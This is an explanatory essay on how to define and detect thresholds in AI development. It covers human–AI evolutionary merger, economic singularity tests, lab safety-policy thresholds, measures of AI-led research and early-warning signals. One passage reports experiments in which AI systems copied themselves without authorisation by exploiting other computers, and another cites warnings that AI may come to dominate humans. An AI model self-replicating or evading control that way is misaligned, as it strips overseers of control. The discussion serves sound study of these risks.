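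If humans and AI did merge, people might not be in charge. In the merger that produced complex cells, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* points out that evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee control to the lineage that started the process. People could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they built the AI.

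### The replies

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) responds to Rainey and Hochberg without rejecting their framework. It distinguishes the evolutionary individual from the cognitive one, in which people and AI jointly maintain and revise their understanding of events. A human–AI combination could become either without becoming the other. Shi describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing a single system of thought, and lists the highest as "not established". One test of closer integration would be whether a person's recollections change the AI's records and those records change what the person later remembers. This is easier to study than inheritance, but a positive result would not show that selection acts on the pair.

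In a criticism published a month after the *PNAS* piece, Nejad Kourki says that human societies do not reproduce as independent units. This objection also counts against a worldwide human–AI system. It is weaker against inherited AI, because a parent and child with copied devices would at least form a line of descent. Rainey himself thinks human societies are very unlikely to become individuals like beehives, since people would have strong reasons to break the burdensome rules that held such a group together.

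Szathmáry, who helped to found the theory, fears a different outcome. With Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, he argues that AI may soon evolve by itself. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warned of a major transition in which AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement would not make humans and AI one individual, so "major transition" now refers to two different outcomes.

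The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but concede that this behaviour did not itself evolve. Copying is only one ingredient of evolution. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) would also check for lasting inheritance of prompts, memories or code, a source of variation, selection pressures, and access to the outside world. Their question, whether a system can "become a lineage", concerns AI alone.

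### The criteria in 2026

| | Can the parts reproduce alone? | What limits conflict? | Does the whole leave offspring like itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell with mitochondria | No | Inheritance from one parent | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Workers rarely, the queen never | Workers eat one another's eggs | Yes |
| Lichen | Some algae can, and the fungus can spread alone but needs a new partner | Shared dispersal, in some cases | Sometimes |
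| People and AI | People can, but AI needs machines that people build and power | Laws, contracts and competition | Not reliably |

Families already pass on some AI. Rainey notes that parents often give children old phones with their apps and data, or share subscriptions. But the models behind those apps serve millions of unrelated people, and an update reaches parents and children at the same time, so differences between families' AI rarely last for a human generation. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that ideas copied easily between people and machines could eventually turn human–AI pairs into units of selection. However, ideas that spread easily between pairs also make the pairs more alike, leaving less variation for selection to act on.

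The dependence is one-sided. AI cannot persist for long without people to supply chips, electricity and repairs, while people had children for hundreds of thousands of years before AI existed. Losing the ability to do a task without AI doesn't change this, because someone who can no longer write a report without it can still have a child, and the child can learn to write.

Humans and AI also lack the shared reproduction that would align their interests. A mitochondrion that made its female host infertile would end its own line, but an AI product that left its users with fewer children could still spread, because companies sell it to new customers whether or not existing users have children.

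### A boundary without a value or a date

Defining the threshold by reproduction avoids several problems with growth curves. The definition needs no singular date, and an economy that had stopped growing could still cross the threshold. It also doesn't imply that anyone will cross it. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's latest paper does not predict the transition but clarifies how people could recognise it.

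Recognising such a threshold would still be difficult. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, warn of circular reasoning, because the new individual, its inheritance and its role as a unit of selection all arise from the same process. One possible measure is the share of offspring that the parts produce outside the whole. This share is practically zero for mitochondria, tiny for honeybee workers, and close to 100% for people in relation to AI. Nobody has said how low it must fall, though the honeybee example shows that it need not reach zero.

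Heredity has no obvious boundary value either. Suppose we score human–AI pairs on some trait. Let *S* be how far the average parent, counted once for each child, lies above the population average, and *b* how strongly children's scores follow their parents'. The average then shifts in each generation by about

*R* = *bS*

Selection can produce evolutionary change at any *b* above zero, so the formula does not mark a point at which pairs become individuals. The process could also be slow. If *b* is 0.4 and *S* is 0.1 standard deviations, a shift of one standard deviation takes 25 generations, or more than 600 years.

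A clearer test would be to repeal the law that acts as a scaffold. If parents and children still passed on AI, and people without inherited AI could no longer raise children, the combination of humans and AI would no longer depend on an outside rule. A parliament could impose Rainey's law within a year, but that degree of dependence might take centuries to evolve. Past transitions offer little help with timing. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years, and none involved laws or engineers.

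Companies might change faster than families. Rainey suggests that a business could store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system and copy that system into new businesses, which would recruit their own staff. Market competition could then favour the businesses that produced the most successful descendants. If each generation of companies lasted three years, ten generations would take 30 years. Franchises already copy routines without AI, but head office usually decides when to open a branch, so the branches do not reproduce independently. Researchers could check whether new firms resemble the firm that supplied their AI more than they resemble other firms using the same underlying model, and whether they found similar firms themselves.

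## Thresholds set in economic and research measurements

Economists and AI laboratories have set thresholds using published figures. Statistical offices report output, wages and productivity every quarter, though none records whether new companies inherit anything from the company that supplied their AI. AI laboratories have begun to publish how much of their own research AI does.

### Nordhaus's six tests

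The economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied the idea that information technology could push the economy across a boundary beyond which growth rises sharply. To make this concrete, he put the boundary at growth of 20% a year. Whether his model economy gets there depends mainly on how easily computers and software can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *s* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and effective capital per worker grows by a factor of *x*, then

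*s*/(1 − *s*) grows by a factor of *x*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

Effective capital takes account of quality, so a computer that is twice as fast counts double.

Suppose capital earns 40% of income and effective capital per worker increases tenfold. If *σ* is 1.25, capital's share rises to 51%, but if *σ* is 0.5, it falls to 6% because the extra machines are of little use without people to work with them. The dividing line is *σ* = 1. Growth can speed up above that value even if innovation continues at a constant rate, while the shortage of workers holds growth back below it.

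Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear in the statistics as a singularity approached, and checked them mostly against American data.

| Quantity | What should happen | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It speeds up | It slowed |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | It rose slowly |
| Price of capital goods | It falls ever faster | It fell slowly, except for computers |
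| Capital relative to output | It rises | It fell slightly |
| Information technology's share of all capital | It rises towards 100% | It rose slowly |
| Wage growth | It speeds up | It slowed |

Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that four of the six results had the wrong sign. The other two quantities rose so slowly that Nordhaus did not expect a singularity before 2100, according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*. But that date assumes that the slow trends will continue, and people who expect a singularity think they will speed up. The tests are therefore better evidence about the decades Nordhaus examined than about the rest of the century.

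Figures for 2026 are still mixed. In the third quarter, American output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the post-war average, so productivity growth still does not meet the test. The division of income has moved more clearly in the predicted direction. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production, in the same quarter. 2026 could be the first full year since 1929 in which that share is below half.

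The price test has become hard to interpret. Under Nordhaus's test, capital should be getting cheaper if a singularity is approaching, so rising chip prices would count as evidence against one. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, treats rising prices for computing power as a possible sign of acceleration, because better software makes every chip more valuable.

### Christiano's two doublings

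In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used world output to distinguish a slow AI takeoff from a fast one. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. He also compared an eight-year doubling with a two-year one in a similar way. If output doubles in *T* years, it grows by an average of 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year.

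| Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3%, roughly the world economy today |
| 14 years | 5%, roughly the world economy from 1950 to 1973 |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose world output grows by 16%, 20%, 25% and 35% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output more than doubles over the first four years, to 2.3 times its starting level, so the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows by 3%, 3%, 5% and 10% before the year in which it doubles, it rises by only 23% over those four years, and the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff would require growth about six times as fast as today's.

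Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but his criterion does not depend on that forecast. It depends on which of two events happens first, without giving a date for either, and it gives no result if neither happens. The result can also be misleading. If a war halved world output and rebuilding restored it within four years, output would have doubled without any new technology.

No current statistic comes near these rates. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. Output would double in about 16 years if that pace lasted, though one strong quarter is poor evidence that it will.

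### Three scenarios for American output in 2030

In September 2026, economists at Anthropic published a model of how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
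| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker's effort | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
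| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all work, and people use it for 60% of that half, or 30% of the total. AI makes that work 2.2 times as productive, a gain of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. Since labour earns 60% of income at the start, the direct gain is roughly 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14%. In the full model, output per unit of labour and capital combined rises by 13.4%. Higher returns also attract investment until the capital stock is 56% larger, which accounts for most of the remaining growth in output.

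The growth rates in the table are logarithmic, so 15.4% corresponds to 16.6% in ordinary terms and a doubling time of 4.5 years. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) puts this growth at more than seven times the current pace, but it is still below both Nordhaus's 20% and Christiano's 19%. An economy could therefore have unemployment of nearly 12%, and pay a quarter less of its income to workers, without crossing either threshold.

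The extreme scenario also shows why a rising capital share is a weak sign of a singularity. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5, but capital's share still rises from 40% to 55% because AI takes over tasks from workers. This can happen whether or not Nordhaus's *σ* is above 1. Wages are just as ambiguous, since compared with a scenario without AI, they end up 11.5% lower in office and professional jobs and 34% higher in all other jobs.

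The model cannot produce a singularity because it leaves out important feedback between research and automation. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the scenarios, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself recursively. Self-improvement therefore helps explain the capabilities the model assumes, but is not one of its results. Some economists who reviewed the draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment.

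### Why output statistics move late

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI could affect 14% of work, and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Korinek and colleagues based the 14% on observed use of Anthropic's model Claude. For the tenth, they started from census surveys in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, then chose a lower figure because those firms use it for only some of their work.

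When a technology affects 1.4% of work, even a large change in its abilities barely changes total output. Output in the three scenarios differs by at most a few tenths of a percent up to mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity were rising. Axios adds that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signals.

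Official output also leaves out much of what people gain from cheap or free services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. That benefit equals more than half a percent of the country's output but isn't counted in it. A medicine that AI helps discover adds nothing to sales until years of trials are over.

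Spending on AI can also raise output before the AI makes anyone more productive. A new data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, even if the AI inside never improves productivity. A jump in output could therefore come from a construction boom. Output could also stay flat during a large change in research.

### What AI companies would count as a crossing

Measurements inside AI laboratories should show change sooner than economic ones. AI companies' safety policies name levels of AI-driven research that would call for stronger safeguards. Some of the measurements for these levels are leading indicators, which change before a threshold is crossed, and others are lagging indicators, which change only afterward.

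Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), a model is "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is "Critical" if it can improve itself recursively, and either of two indicators is enough to show this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

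Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at twice the average rate of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, or two years of progress in one. The 2025 text measures progress by effective computing power, which combines more chips with better software, and estimates that it grew about 35-fold a year. Doubling that pace would mean growth of about 1,000-fold in a year. The increase may be "observed or projected", so the threshold can be met after the speed-up has happened or beforehand, on the basis of a forecast.

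Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) includes both a leading and a lagging indicator. One level concerns AI that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google, at a comparable cost. This is a leading indicator because the ability could exist before anyone used it widely. Another level requires AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This is a lagging indicator, and the quoted wording includes no number.

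A company that worked three times as fast as before would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's lagging one. Whether a threshold is crossed also depends on the baseline. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Comparing progress with 2018–2024 instead could give a different result. If a chip shortage halved the pace of research and AI then doubled it, progress would match its historical rate even though AI had made it twice as fast.

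It is also unclear how much faster staff must work before overall progress doubles. Anthropic estimated that this would take about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that staff working five times as fast would be enough. Suppose staff work four times as fast, and progress rises as a fixed power of their speed. Progress is then 1.3 times as fast if doubling it takes a 40-fold gain, and 1.8 times as fast if doubling it takes a fivefold gain. Nobody can say how close Anthropic is to its threshold without knowing how staff speed converts into overall progress.

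### Code and staff productivity

The fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*. It says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, and gives several measures of progress towards it.

| Figure | How Anthropic obtained it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of new production code in May 2026 | Software traced each line to its source | It misses some of Claude's lines, and other programs generated some of the rest |
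| Engineers added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | A count of lines in the second quarter of 2026 | Lines differ greatly in value |
| Research staff produced 4 times as much as they would without AI | The median guess in a March poll of 130 employees | People often overestimate such gains |
| Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks | Another Claude model judged the sessions | Both models may overlook the same mistakes |
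| Claude made a small training program 52 times as fast | A test that Anthropic repeats for every model | The result depends on how slow the original program is |
| Claude chose a better next step than the researcher in 64% of cases | A Claude model that knew how the work turned out judged 129 choices | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course |

The last figure depends heavily on which cases were selected. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The original set is still useful for comparing models, since the best result on it rose from 51% to 64% in five months.

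Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The amount of code and AI's share of it can both rise without any benefit. If a team writes 100 lines and an AI adds 900 that nobody needs, output grows tenfold and the AI's share is 90%. Good work can also reduce the amount of code, as when an engineer replaces a long program with a short one. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

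Useful code can also accumulate faster than the next stage of work can handle it. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes programming eight times as fast. Development then takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 65% as long, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic reports that people's capacity to review code has already become a bottleneck.

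One experiment in the report comes closer to measuring research itself. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling of performance in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the method did not work cleanly on full-scale models.

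### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, the extent to which AI does the work of AI research. Claude "led" about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at the estimate:

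1. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records, messages and documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model graded the tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy).

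At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

This measure is better than a count of lines of code because it covers research as well as programming, and useless extra lines do not raise it. But each grade has a cutoff, and if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved them all across it. The jump from 1% to 26% may therefore exaggerate how much Claude improved.

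The share also does not measure how fast research is. Suppose every task takes equal time, people do them one after another, and Claude finishes its 26% instantly. Research would then be 1.35 times as fast. To reach Anthropic's twofold speed-up, the remaining 74% would have to go about 1.5 times as fast. That is possible, since Claude helps with most of those tasks too, but the 26% figure does not measure how much faster they go, or the exponent *r*.

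### TasteVal

Once AI can write the code and run the experiments, research depends more on choosing the right experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill, which it calls research taste, on eight new AI research problems. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret results. A separate AI programmer, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip.

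Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI advice, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

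The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can come from the same data. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the chip time doubles and reaches 1 after 40 hours. A model that always scores 0.1 higher reaches 1 after 20 hours, so its efficiency multiplier is 2, although its final score is only 10% better. A model that scores 0.2 higher has a multiplier of 4. Each additional 0.1 in score doubles efficiency, much as equal gains in chess rating multiply the odds of winning by the same factor. Efficiency may be the more relevant measure for forecasting the speed of research, because chip time is expensive.

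Neither measure shows that models have original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the result doesn't show a human advantage. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little time and compute to invent something new.

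Each problem also had a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving.

Other evidence on choosing research ideas is less favourable to AI. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but not its specific approaches. This method penalises a good idea that no human had, so it measures resemblance to human researchers better than it measures quality. Anthropic also found that models were worse than safety researchers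 at predicting which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

### Three questions for each threshold

A threshold is of limited use if outsiders can't measure it, if it can be crossed while little changes, or if a lot can change without it being crossed. Every threshold in this section has at least one of these weaknesses.

| Threshold | Can outsiders measure it? | Could little change despite a crossing? | Could much change without one? |
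|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus: capital's share nears 100% | Yes | Hardly, although a small rise means little | Yes, if AI transforms research before the economy |
| Christiano: output doubles in four years | Yes, after the event | Yes, in a recovery from a disaster | Yes, growth of 17% a year would miss it |
| OpenAI: an engineer's help for every researcher | No | Yes, if chips limit progress | Yes, if AI contributes ideas but little engineering |
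| OpenAI: a superhuman research agent | Partly, by testing released models | Yes, if nobody can afford to run many copies | Yes, if narrower systems automate research together |
| OpenAI: progress five times as fast | Partly, from release dates and test scores | Unlikely if it lasts for months | Yes, at three times the speed |
| Anthropic: progress twice as fast | Only with internal data | Yes, if the increase comes from buying chips | Yes, if AI offsets a slowdown |
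| Google DeepMind: AI can replace any research team | No | Yes, if it works no faster or cheaper | Yes, if AI speeds teams up without replacing them |

The economic thresholds are the easiest to measure because statistical offices publish the data and use the same methods each year. But they can miss almost everything that happens inside a laboratory. The research thresholds would register such changes sooner, but outsiders have to rely on the companies for data. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Benchmarks like TasteVal fill part of the gap, but outsiders can run them only on models they have access to, and companies often use new models internally before releasing them.

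An alternative is to let outsiders inspect a company's research. In October 2026, the research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled how large the speed-up was. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. These evaluators could measure Anthropic's twofold threshold far better than outsiders can now, but the public could check their findings only if Anthropic let them publish the data.

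## Warning signs before a transition and dating after it

Even complete data from inside a laboratory might not reveal an approaching tipping point, because the quantity about to jump may have barely changed. In the model of AI adoption by Frigerio and colleagues, only about 5% of people use AI just before adoption climbs above 99%. Ecologists and climate scientists face the same problem with lakes, fish stocks and ocean currents. Some therefore measure how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances, because that speed can change well before the system's average state does.

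### Critical slowing down

In 2009 Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues reviewed the theory behind this approach in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. In the earlier picture of a ball in a valley, the valley gets flatter as a tipping point approaches, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a push. This effect is called critical slowing down. In the magnet model described earlier, if the magnetisation changes at a rate equal to the slope, a small disturbance halves in 1.4 units of time when the outside field is zero. Halving takes 3.8 units when the field is −0.04, and at the tipping point, −0.048, the pull back towards the old state disappears.

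Researchers can measure the recovery time by disturbing a system on purpose. Most natural systems are too large for that, but weather and accidents disturb them all the time. Suppose a random shock arrives once per period and the system keeps a fraction *a* of its last deviation from the stable state:

*y*ₙ₊₁ = *ay*ₙ + *σe*ₙ

Here *y*ₙ is the deviation in period *n*, *σ* the typical size of a shock, and *e*ₙ a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The new shock doesn't depend on the old deviation, so their variances add up. Once the variance *V* has settled, *V* = *a*²*V* + *σ*², which gives

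*V* = *σ*²/(1 − *a*²)

| Fraction kept, *a* | Periods until a disturbance halves | Variance if *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

As *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises about fourfold, even though the shocks are no larger. The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one measurement and the next, equals *a* in this model, so it rises too. Near a tipping point we should therefore see slower recovery and larger, longer-lasting fluctuations.

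These signals are of little use for predicting what will happen next. Scheffer and colleagues note that they can also appear near a threshold where a system changes steeply but without a jump. The date of a transition is uncertain too, because a large disturbance can push a system out of its stable state long before that state disappears.

### Yeast populations and a lake

In the cleanest test, reported in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew yeast in table sugar. Yeast cells break this sugar down outside their walls, so each cell also feeds its neighbours. A dense population thrives on this shared food, but a sparse one can die out. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each population into fresh food and discarded the rest. Keeping one part in 1,400 instead of one part in 750 had the same effect as a higher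 death rate.

They first located the tipping point. When they diluted the yeast between 500-fold and 1,600-fold each day, dense populations settled at a stable density and sparse ones went extinct. At higher dilutions, every population died out. They then tracked at least 46 populations for five days at each of several dilutions. Near the tipping point, the standard deviation of the density was more than twice as large as it was far from it, and more than four times as large relative to the average density. Fluctuations stayed correlated for more than a week near the tipping point, compared with less than two days far from it.

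The two measurements roughly agree. Correlation times of two and seven days correspond to *a* = 0.61 and *a* = 0.87 per day. If the shocks stay the same size, the formula above implies that the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.6. Populations at higher dilutions were also more fragile. A one-day dose of salt wiped them out, while populations at lower dilutions recovered.

This is strong evidence because Dai and colleagues knew where the tipping point was without relying on the signals. But they compared many populations, each kept under constant conditions, whereas a forecaster would have to watch a single population drift towards collapse.

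Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, came closer to that situation by experimenting on a whole lake. It held mostly small fish, along with 39 adult largemouth bass, which are predators. The researchers added 42 more bass over two summers, and the bass produced almost 1,300 young. The small fish hid or were eaten, the tiny animals they had fed on became larger, and the amount of algae began to swing up and down. The researchers compared the algae with those in a neighbouring lake that they left alone. In the lake with added bass, the variance in algae rose and recovery at times slowed almost to a stop in 2009 and 2010.

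The signals appeared more than a year before the new food web was complete, but the change was already under way. Nobody tried to reverse it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning came early enough to be useful. Conditions were also ideal, because Carpenter and colleagues added the fish slowly compared with how fast algae respond, measured the algae every five minutes, and had a second lake with the same weather. They warn that the signals may fail if something pushes a system across its threshold too quickly or if the measurements are poor.

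### Collapses that happen by chance

Outside the laboratory, researchers often test warning signals on past collapses, which can be misleading. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations under constant conditions, so no tipping point was approaching. A few populations died out anyway by chance. When they looked only at those, variance and autocorrelation had often risen before the collapse.

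When a population goes extinct by chance, it usually does so through several bad steps in quick succession. Each measurement then resembles the one before and lies far from the average, which looks just like critical slowing down. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the point to any unusually large swing, even one from which the system recovers. A historian who picked ten famous revolutions and found growing unrest before each would face the same problem. To test whether unrest is a warning sign, the historian would also have to include countries where unrest grew and no revolution followed.

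When tipping points are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a tipping point, and the signals rise in 80% of those 10 and in 10% of the others. The signals then rise in 107 lakes, only 8 of which are approaching one. Boettiger and Hastings found that a stricter method, which fits an explicit model of a tipping point to the data, raised no false alarms in their simulations, though they thought the bias could still affect it.

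Some abrupt changes may give no warning. Greenland warmed abruptly many times during the last ice age, in what are called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. *Tipping points* (Ditlevsen and Johnsen, 2010) examined a detailed ice core and found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of these events. The paper concluded that random fluctuations had probably pushed the climate from one state into another, in which case nobody could have predicted the events until they were about to happen.

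Ditlevsen and Johnsen also insisted that variance and autocorrelation must rise together. If the shocks double in size, variance quadruples without any loss of stability, so a rise in variance alone proves little. They rejected earlier reports of warnings before abrupt climate changes that relied only on autocorrelation. Their conclusion about the ice age is still open to dispute, because *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* reports weak warning signals when all the events are analysed together. A signal that appears only in the average of many events might help to explain them, but it would be of little use for predicting the next one.

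### Predicted dates from 2050 to infinity

If a system's stability is falling, researchers can try to calculate when it will run out by extending the trend. In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen did this for the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water northwards, and predicted that it would collapse around the middle of this century.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the same method to synthetic data from a system that cannot tip, and it gave a tipping date every time. Two simpler methods, which extend the trend in a warning signal, gave a date in about three quarters and about half of cases. All three methods assume that a tipping point lies ahead, so they are poor tests of whether one exists.

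The results for the real Atlantic depended on the data. Nobody has measured the current directly for long enough, so researchers infer its strength from sea temperatures, using different temperature records and different ways to infer it. Depending on the combination, the method gave dates from the 2000s to after 4700, or no date at all. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for errors in the temperature records, the range ran from 2050 to infinity.

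Small errors in *a* can make the range this wide. If estimates of *a* rise from 0.60 to 0.70 in a century, a straight line through them reaches 1, where recovery stops, after another 300 years. If each estimate could be wrong by 0.05, the true rise might have been from 0.55 to 0.75, which leaves only 125 years. Or *a* might have stayed at 0.65, in which case the line never reaches 1.

Ben-Yami and colleagues still found significant slowing in the Atlantic after allowing for these errors. This is a claim that the current is now less stable than it used to be, which could be true even if the current never collapses.

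Slowing also doesn't show what would follow a collapse. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, notes that simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have four alternative stable states, including ones in which only the north or the south melts. Researchers need a detailed model of the ice sheet to tell which state a signal points to. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because the signals were attractive as a way to do without such a model.

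### Could the signals work for AI?

Critical slowing down can only appear in a system that has a stable state to return to. Growth that runs to infinity has no such state, and neither does a prediction horizon. A smooth loss of human influence, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, might not produce it either. The natural candidates for it are tipping points in how people work, such as the one in Frigerio and colleagues' model. Even there, using it as a warning sign requires conditions that mostly don't hold for AI.

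For warning signs to appear in time, conditions have to change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover. When Lohmann simulated a system pushed quickly past its tipping point, variance and autocorrelation rose clearly only long after that point, shortly before the system jumped. AI probably changes too fast for these signs to give timely warning about many of the things people care about. In the TasteVal tests, the efficiency of the leading models doubled every three months, while retraining for a new occupation can take years. Because the jump is delayed, a system that has passed its tipping point but not yet jumped can sometimes still return if the conditions change back in time.

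The records also have to be long. The standard error of an autocorrelation *a* estimated from *n* measurements is about √((1 − *a*²)/*n*). To distinguish a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 from chance variation, we would need about 126 measurements before the rise and as many after it, or 63 years of quarterly figures. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 would require 12 years of quarterly figures. Chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, so by the end of 2026 there were only about 16 quarters of data. Daily figures don't solve the problem if people take months to change their habits, because each day's figure then almost repeats the previous day's. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* reports that even ecologists rarely have records that are long and good enough, and cites a large survey of field data that seldom detected threshold responses.

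The third condition is that the system stays close to a steady state. AI use has grown ever since chatbots appeared, so it has no normal level to return to. An analyst would first have to subtract a trend. If the real trend is curved and the analyst subtracts a straight line, the remainder stays above zero for a while and then below it, which looks like slow recovery. A more flexible trend avoids this error but also removes some of the slow fluctuations that serve as the warning sign.

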